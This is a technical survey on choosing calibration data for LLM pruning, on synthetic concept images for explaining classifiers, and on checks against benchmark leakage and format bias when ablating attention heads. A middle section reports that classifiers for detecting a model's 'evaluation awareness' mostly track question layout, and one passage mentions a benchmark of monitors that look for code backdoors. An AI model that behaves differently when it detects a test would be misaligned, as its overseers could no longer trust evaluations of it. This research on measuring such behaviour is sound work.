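Pruning deletes weights to make a model smaller, much like a large-scale ablation. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, rely on a small sample of text called a calibration set. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of 0.8 on an input of strength 0.1 scores only 0.08, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. If the sample contains no code, inputs that are active mainly on code will look weak, and Wanda may delete weights the model needs for programming. SparseGPT also uses the sample to adjust the remaining weights.

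The first extensive study, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), found that the calibration sample can substantially affect the compressed model. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) showed that C4, a collection of web text and the usual default, gives reliable results but not the best ones. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) proposed having the model generate the sample, because its output should resemble its training data. However, in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), a model generating text freely often produced program code, which may be a poor sample for preserving its English.

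Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, compared all three sources on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They deleted half of its weights with SparseGPT and measured accuracy in percent:

| Calibration text | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | OlympiadBench | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 93.0 | 92.3 | 43.8 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 65.2 |
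| Web text (C4) | 89.4 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 38.7 | 26.6 | 50.9 |
| Benchmark training text | 90.8 | 86.7 | 31.3 | 46.5 | 24.4 | 55.9 |
| Model's own solutions | 91.6 | 89.0 | 34.3 | 50.6 | 34.8 | 60.1 |
| Selected own solutions | 91.1 | 89.9 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 38.8 | 62.0 |

The benchmark text consists of questions and worked solutions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. It helped with mathematics but not with the science questions in GPQA. The model's own solutions were to the same questions, so only the solutions were synthetic. The model's solutions did better than the benchmark's on all five tests.

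The advantage came from the model's reasoning. When Xiang and colleagues removed the thinking that precedes each answer, the average fell to 55.7%, about the same as with the benchmark's solutions. Solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, gave 58.3%, compared with 62.0% for the model's own. Whether the solutions were correct hardly mattered. On the three hardest benchmarks, the average was 40.6% with incorrect solutions and 41.3% with correct ones.

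For the last row of the table, Xiang and colleagues kept only medium-length solutions to questions that the model often got wrong. They chose these rules by comparing scores on the same benchmarks, so selection bias may explain part of the 1.9-point gain. On two other models, the gain was between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

Averages can hide what a sample fails to protect. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, deleted 60% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights with SparseGPT, using 128 passages from each source. The table gives the pruned model's scores as a percentage of the original's:

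| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mix of real text | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Model's own text, unguided | 57.2 | 84.0 | 26.4 | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| Model's own text, balanced and filtered | 56.1 | 85.5 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 57.1 |

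When web text guided the pruning, the model kept most of its commonsense ability but lost nearly all its ability to program. A mix with equal parts for the four abilities beat each of the 15 single sources on average. Removing the code quarter from this mix lowered the code score from 52.3% to 19.9%. The choice of data matters less when pruning is mild. The balanced mix beat C4 by 18.8 points with 60% of the weights deleted, but by only 4.6 points with 30% deleted.

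The last row is close to a fair comparison of synthetic and real data. The model's own text did slightly worse than the real mix in LLaMA but better in Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 75.8% against 74.0%. Within each model, the order was the same on a separate set of benchmarks, though that set's two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, reuse problems from the main benchmarks with stricter checks.

Asking the model for all four types of text raised the LLaMA average to 49.2%, only 2.5 points above the unguided version, when Xu and colleagues picked passages at random from that text. Two filters added another 7.9 points. One preferred passages with few repeated phrases, and the other kept only passages whose perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) fell within the range for real text of that type. Those ranges came from real text, although the method is meant for teams without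 suitable real text.

Some models have several alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Removing whole experts is closer to choosing components than deleting single weights is. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, did this in gpt-oss-20b. They kept the experts that best reproduced each layer's original output on the sample:

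| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 36.5% | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 40.8% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| Web text (C4) | 38.9% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Varied private corpus, partly rewritten by language models | 40.5% | 61.1% | 50.8% |

All three pruned models beat the original, so some experts may have been hurting performance, like the heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed. The choice of text changed the average by only about a point. Each narrower source gave the best result on the benchmark it resembled, and the varied corpus came close on both. *AIMER* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which adding code to the sample often preserved programming ability, while more web text often helped with general tasks.

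Salim and colleagues also found that larger samples did not consistently help. Using English text to choose which experts to remove worked well on tests in seven languages when they removed a moderate number, but less well when they removed more.

Adding a second source can lower a pruned model's accuracy. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), adding text from PTB to a sample from WikiText-2 improved the pruned model's predictions on PTB but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks from 45.7% to 42.0%. PTB may be a poor source, since it came last in *GRASPrune* (2026), where average accuracy was 58.6% with PTB, 61.2% with C4 and 61.4% with WikiText-2.

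Text that looks good to a person is not necessarily a good calibration sample. *NIRVANA* (2025) compared individual passages and found that an incoherent, fantasy-like one gave the best pruned model on every dataset tested. A single passage is too little evidence to recommend calibrating on incoherent text, but it suggests that coherence is not the main requirement.

Some damage also remains with a broader sample. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), replacing English text with a balanced mix of languages raised a pruned model's accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but the gap between the two formats stayed at about 44 points. A team that tested only multiple choice would still miss most of the harm.

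### Generated pictures of a concept

Researchers who explain image classifiers also need example data. To find out whether a classifier uses the concept of stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of stripes and look for matching activity inside the model. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different example datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain.

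*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators could supply example images of concepts. It used 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "steeple", with 50 to 120 real images of each. Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 each generated 200 images per concept from a fixed prompt template.

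A concept vector is the direction in a layer's activity that distinguishes images of a concept from unrelated images. The vectors computed from real and generated images had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity varied widely between concepts. It was 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed", depending on the generator, and 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

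The generated images were also too alike. Vectors from two random halves of a generated set agreed more closely than vectors from two equally large real samples, at every sample size tested. This suggests that the generator keeps producing the same few versions of a concept.

Astolfi and colleagues then calculated an importance score, which estimates how much a concept contributes to the classifier's score for a class. The calculation traces the class score back to the layer's activity, counts the activity that matches the concept vector, and adds it up over the parts of the photograph where the concept appears. To test the scores, they used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept, such as a dalmatian's spots, out of the photographs. The edits lowered the importance score by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated images.

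The generated vectors therefore respond about half as strongly to the removal of the concept, partly because they usually gave lower scores to begin with. The importance of "spotted" for dalmatians was 0.171 with real images and 0.018 to 0.032 with generated ones, which leaves little room for a drop. A researcher who relied on the generated images could conclude that the classifier hardly uses spots. Like Checkervarty's experiments, these left the model itself unchanged, so a low score doesn't show that ablating the matching activity would have little effect.

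### Variety, realism and difficulty

Variety in what the model has to do or recognise helped in all three areas. Checkervarty's instruction classifier needed examples of every type of failure, and LLaMA needed code in the sample to keep its ability to program. More examples of the same thing helped much less, and 200 images per concept did not make up for how similar the images were. The result in *GPrune-LLM* is an exception, but that test mixed two sources of ordinary text and did not add a missing ability.

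Real data worked better for the classifiers and the concept vectors, but in pruning, the model's own text matched or beat real text. This is probably because the tasks have different aims. A vector for stripes has to match stripes in real photographs, whereas pruning has to preserve what the model already does, and the model's own text is a good record of that. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) argues that a good calibration sample is representative and diverse in the activity it produces inside the model. By this standard, realism alone would not make a sample good, and even an incoherent passage could be a good sample.

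A team searching for a head to ablate probably needs both types of realism. Its synthetic questions have to produce the same activity in the model as the benchmark's questions, and the same answers have to score well on both.

Two studies also define difficulty differently, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. For Checkervarty, a difficult kind of conversation is one that takes many examples to learn, while for Xiang and colleagues, a difficult question is one the model often gets wrong. Checkervarty concludes that difficulty doesn't explain how much data a classifier needs. Xiang and colleagues got better pruned models with hard questions (61.8% on average) than with easy ones (58.3%), but the hard questions also had solutions more than three times as long, which gave the pruning method more reasoning to work with.

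A team could check the coverage of its probe set before using the benchmark. If its program generates six kinds of question, the team can choose a head using five of them, measure the gain on the sixth, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. A head that helps only on the kinds used to choose it probably won't help on any new kinds the benchmark may contain. None of these studies ran this test on heads or layers. It needs no real data, and if the team saves every head's score on every question, it takes only a little more computing than the original search.

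## What can still leak, and how to check for it

Even if a team's generated questions share no image, sentence or answer with the benchmark, the benchmark can still influence which head the team chooses, for example through the layout of the questions or the generator's training data. Comparing wording catches few of these leaks, so each needs its own check.

### Habits tied to the layout

An intervention may raise a score only because it corrects a bias that the layout brings out, such as favouring option A. Suppose a model answers 400 questions with four options each and reliably gets 240 right. On another 80 it slightly favours the right option, and on the last 80 a wrong one, but a stronger bias towards the letter A makes it answer A on all 160. If the right answers to these 160 are spread evenly across the four letters, the model gets 40 of them right, for a total of 280, or 70%.

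Now the team ablates a head that causes the habit. The model follows its leanings, gets 240 + 80 = 320 right and scores 80%. The model has become no better at counting, but a similar gain will appear on any benchmark with four lettered options where the model is often unsure. The gain depends on how the team asks the questions:

| Test | Before ablation | After ablation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
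| Right answer equally often A, B, C and D | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Right answer is A in 60% of questions | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| Each question in four orders, scores added up | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Model writes the number itself | 80% | 80% | 0 |

For the third row, the team asks each question four times, moving the options so that each one appears once beside each letter. It then adds up the log probabilities the model gave each option. Every option appears beside the letter A once, so the advantage of that letter cancels if it is always the same size.

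The problem in the second row can arise when a language model writes the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), LLaMA models tend to put the correct answer at A and Qwen3 models at B, and almost all the models tested use D too rarely. A team can avoid this by having its program put the correct answer in a random position.

Such habits can change accuracy by several points. A system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 test questions. Asking each question with its answer options in three different orders and taking a majority vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, with no change to the model. Fifty questions is a very small sample, though, and the system still chose D for 20 of them after the vote.

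*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) offers a more precise check that uses two measures. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option when the options are reordered. The positional skew is how unevenly the model picks the letters on the questions where its choice changes. In the example above, the flip rate is 40% before the ablation and zero after it, which would expose the source of the gain. But a low flip rate doesn't mean that the answers are right, because combining several orders can also produce the same wrong option every time.

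Shuffling the options doesn't help if their content gives the answer away. If a program always makes its wrong options by subtracting one, adding one and adding two, the right count is the second-smallest number in any order. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests for this by showing a model only the options and putting the correct one in each position in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options picks each position at some fixed rate, so its four accuracies are these rates and add up to one. A sum clearly above one means the model recognises the correct option without the question.

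A test on a second benchmark doesn't rule out a format habit if the layout is the same. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to the option labels on one visual benchmark, V\*Bench. The attention of the same heads again indicated which kinds of label the model handled well on another benchmark, A-OKVQA. The team should therefore also change the template, for instance by asking for a number or a yes or no. A gain that shrinks under a new template suggests a habit but doesn't prove one, because the model may use different heads to count when the answer format changes.

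### A classifier that recognised the layout of a test

Format can also mislead researchers about what they have found inside a model. Several teams have used activation classifiers to look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They usually train these on benchmark questions and user chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose.

In March 2026, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of the user prompts as multiple-choice or structured word problems. Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, stood in for test prompts in a casual format. The table gives the share of prompts that a classifier on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled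 as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The classifier with the usual training followed the layout almost perfectly and the purpose hardly at all. Devbunova ruled out several other explanations:

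- **Length.** The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled user prompts with matching lengths.
- **Tone.** Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, caused the classifier to label almost none of them as evaluation.
- **Leaked answers.** Some rewritten prompts contained an answer by mistake. After Devbunova removed these answers, the share labelled as evaluation rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the mistake had been hiding part of the effect.

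The second row is weaker evidence that a classifier can learn the purpose of a prompt. The classifier's training and test prompts came from the same four groups, so it may have just learned to recognise each source. Devbunova also tested only one model and linear classifiers, and doesn't conclude that models lack evaluation awareness.

A team that used the first classifier to choose a steering direction would probably change how the model responds to multiple-choice layouts. The team can avoid this by putting each kind of content into each format when it builds the probe set.

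### Generators that have read the benchmark

A language model that writes the probe questions may have seen the benchmark in training, and may repeat or reword its items. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about the Wikipedia passages used in two reading benchmarks. They compared 50 of its questions for each benchmark with the human-written questions on the same passages. For DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, nine of the 50 paraphrased an existing question. For CondaQA, which tests negation, none of the 50 did, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be several percent.

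Gill and colleagues concluded that the original datasets were unlikely to be a significant source of contamination. Some DROP passages have up to 70 human-written questions, so a model could easily write a similar one without remembering it. But the cause doesn't matter for a probe set, which contains nine reworded test questions whether the model remembered them or came up with them independently.

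Exact checks search for identical runs of words. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of its generated documents shared a run of ten words with any benchmark item. Shorter runs catch more copies but also raise more false alarms, which *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) accepted in searching for runs of 6 to 13 tokens. If a probe set copies the benchmark's template, every question would match on a phrase such as "answer with the letter of the correct option". The team has to remove the template first, but this may reduce a counting question to a single word, such as "dogs", which is too short for these checks.

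Near-duplicate checks measure how many short word sequences two texts share, and flag pairs above a threshold such as 80%. They catch copies with a few changed words but can miss a problem that has been fully reworded. For example, "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5; how many are left?" and "A baker sells five of a dozen loaves; what remains?" are the same problem but share no word sequences.

Meaning-based checks can find such pairs. A model turns each text into a vector, a search finds the closest vectors, and a second model judges whether the two items are equivalent. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP and of 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. They then measured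 how many of these pairs the usual checks would have removed:

| Check | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 identical characters in a row | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| A shared run of 13 (13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Near-duplicate check plus 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Meaning-based checks also make mistakes. Only 60–85% of the pairs with a vector similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so the judge is necessary. But the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other, and it wrongly labeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

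Training on reworded benchmark items can raise scores substantially. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%. Its accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, did not change, but the model was close to guessing there. Training on reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely helped. Reworded MBPP problems also improved performance on a separate programming benchmark.

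Choosing one head leaks much less than fine-tuning does. In the earlier calculation with 784 useless heads and 400 probe questions, ablating the winning head gained 5 points, or 20 right answers, by luck. Suppose 18% of the probe questions are reworded benchmark questions, as in the DROP sample, and the ablation affects both versions of a question the same way. About 3.6 of the 20 lucky answers carry over to the benchmark. On 1,000 benchmark questions, this adds 0.36 points, about a quarter of the 1.4-point gain in the counting example. If all 400 probe questions were reworded benchmark questions, all 20 lucky answers would carry over and add 2 points.

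### Reused photographs and passages

A team might build its synthetic set by having a model write new questions about existing COCO photographs. If the benchmark also uses COCO, the same photograph of three dogs behind a fence may be in both sets, with "How many dogs are there?" in one and "How many animals are behind the fence?" in the other. An ablation that happens to help the model detect the third dog will help on both questions, and comparing their wording will not reveal that they share a photograph.

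The team can compare the photographs' file numbers, and then their perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Hashes can miss heavy crops and a second photograph of the same scene. Dividing the material by source before anyone writes a question is safer. *ObserverBench* divides its data by programming problem in a test of monitors that look for backdoors in code, so the honest solution to a problem and the one with a backdoor always go into the same part of the data.

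Reusing the source doesn't guarantee realistic questions either. Gill and colleagues generated versions of benchmarks from the benchmarks' own passages, but the generated versions were easier for language models than the human-written ones, and the models ranked differently on them.

### Generating from the test questions

A team may also show its generator the test questions as examples of what to write. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) does this openly to improve a vision-language model, BAGEL-7B. The model is given each test question without its answer, writes similar questions and their answers, and then generates images to match. It also checks that each image supports the intended answer. It can use these examples in its prompt or as training data before it answers the test question.

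Kaya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three versions of these examples, with equal numbers of each. The table gives the average relative gain over 17 benchmarks:

| Kept from the test question | Newly generated | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Image | +1.57% |
| Image | Question | −2.14% |
| Neither | Question and image | +4.35% |

The version that keeps neither the question nor the image gained the most, and a search for copied content would not flag it. But all three versions depend on the test questions, so if the benchmark asks about dogs behind fences, the generator will produce examples of them. When Kaya and colleagues applied the method on one benchmark and tested on others, the gain averaged 4.3% within the same domain and 0.5% across domains, so most of the benefit was specific to the type of task.

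This is adaptation to the test input, which is useful for getting the best possible answers to a batch of unlabelled questions. Kaya and colleagues call the setting "target-conditioned" and use the test answers only for scoring. But a team that chooses a head this way can't call the choice independent of the benchmark, because the test questions influence it.

A leak may not be visible in the finished probe set, so the team has to keep a record of everything the generator received. If the team has already used test questions as seeds, it can estimate the leak's effect by repeating the search with seeds from only half of the benchmark and comparing the gains on the two halves. With 500 questions in each half and a tenth of the answers changing between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in gains is 2 percentage points, so this comparison would detect only a large leak.

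### Faults in the test itself

Even when a head is chosen without leakage, the test must be able to measure its effect. Kadir and Sonntag converted eight existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about single pictures and about grids of four. They checked the conversions with the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, using 400 items per dataset.

In the answer-key check, the model was told which picture in the grid held the answer, so its accuracy should be close to 100%. It was 99.3% on ImageNet but only 28.2% on SpatialRGPT, because the conversion had lost the markers that the questions refer to. If a model can't answer even with this help, the test can't show whether a head matters.

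The blank-image check replaces the picture with an empty one, which should reduce accuracy to 25%. Accuracy on all eight grid tests fell close to that, to between 22% and 30%. For the single-picture tests, Kadir and Sonntag used an unrelated photograph instead, and the model still got 73% right on MathVista and 61% on CV-Bench. One reason is that "1" was the correct answer to about 80% of the CV-Bench items.

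Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that models answering without an image may rely on patterns in the text or form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Rewriting the questions could help with the text patterns but probably not with the imagined pictures. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this division as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervention.

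Kadir and Sonntag also recommend checking for duplicate options, which appeared in their conversions. If "sofa" and "couch" are both options and only one counts as correct, an ablation can change the score just by changing which word the model prefers.

They also built a set of 14 tasks to compare how well different heads steer the model. Before the comparison, they flagged three tasks where similar-looking wrong options had created shortcuts. Across all 14 tasks, the heads from the gaze-head search scored 0.142 and the random heads 0.115. Without the three flagged tasks, the scores were 0.139 and 0.102, so the faulty tasks had hidden part of the difference.

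One of the 11 remaining tasks also looks faulty. In a grid task built from MathVista, the model got 34 of 40 questions right with a blank image and 33 with the real one. The prompt contained one question, and the wrong options were answers to other questions, so the model could often tell which answer fitted without the image. In the other conversion of MathVista, each option was a question with its answer, and accuracy with a blank image was only 27.5%.

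A team should run these checks on the unmodified model before identifying any candidate heads, so that the heads' scores can't influence which tasks the team drops.

### Selecting in stages

*ObserverBench* chooses heads through a fixed sequence of steps that other teams could follow. It uses Qwen2.5-7B with prompts that list pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeat one letter. The model should then give the matching colour. The last step below is not part of *ObserverBench*, but it is necessary to support a claim of transfer.

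1. **Divide the generated questions before scoring any head.** *ObserverBench* assigned 3,072 new prompts to separate banks and kept the 2,612 on which the unmodified model clearly preferred the right answer to the two wrong ones. It then picked 1,536 of these in an order unrelated to the model's scores.
2. **Rank every candidate with a cheap measure.** On one bank, it ranked all 784 heads by how much more attention they sent to the right answer than to the wrong ones.
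3. **Intervene on a shortlist, using a second bank.** It ablated only the top 32 heads, one at a time. With 400 questions, this would take 12,800 answers instead of 313,600, though a useful head with unremarkable attention would never reach this stage.
4. **Select by a fixed rule.** It resampled the prompts many times to estimate how uncertain each head's effect was, and ranked the heads by the lower end of that range. A large but unreliable effect therefore counted for less. With at most two heads per layer, this left eight heads in six layers.
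5. **Confirm on fresh questions.** On 256 new prompts, ablating the eight heads cut the model's margin for the right answer by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for similar heads from the same layers. When *ObserverBench* set the outputs to zero instead of their averages, the cuts were 4.08 and 0.53.
6. **Run the real benchmark once.** The team tests the unmodified model, the chosen heads and many matched random controls together, with the options in several orders and at least one other template.

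The fixed rule should also allow the team to choose no intervention. In a related experiment on GPT-2, *ObserverBench* chose ablations meant to lower the model's margin by a set amount. For the smallest target reduction, the chosen ablations missed by 46% more than no ablation did.

The code may not follow the written plan. In the GPT-2 experiment, an audit found that an earlier scoring rule had allowed a different ablation to be chosen for each prompt with knowledge of the outcome. The author corrected the rule before looking at any validation or test results.

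The confirmation in step 5 is strong evidence that the eight heads did not stand out merely by chance, but it applies only to prompts the model could already handle. Without that filter, the model predicted the right next word only 24% of the time. The 256 prompts also came from the same generator as the others, so they share its format and any mismatch with real text.

Only the run on real data can detect that mismatch. If the gain held on fresh generated questions but disappears on the benchmark, the heads did not transfer, and any new choice needs a new test set. The team should save the answer to every question under every condition so that later analyses don't require another run.
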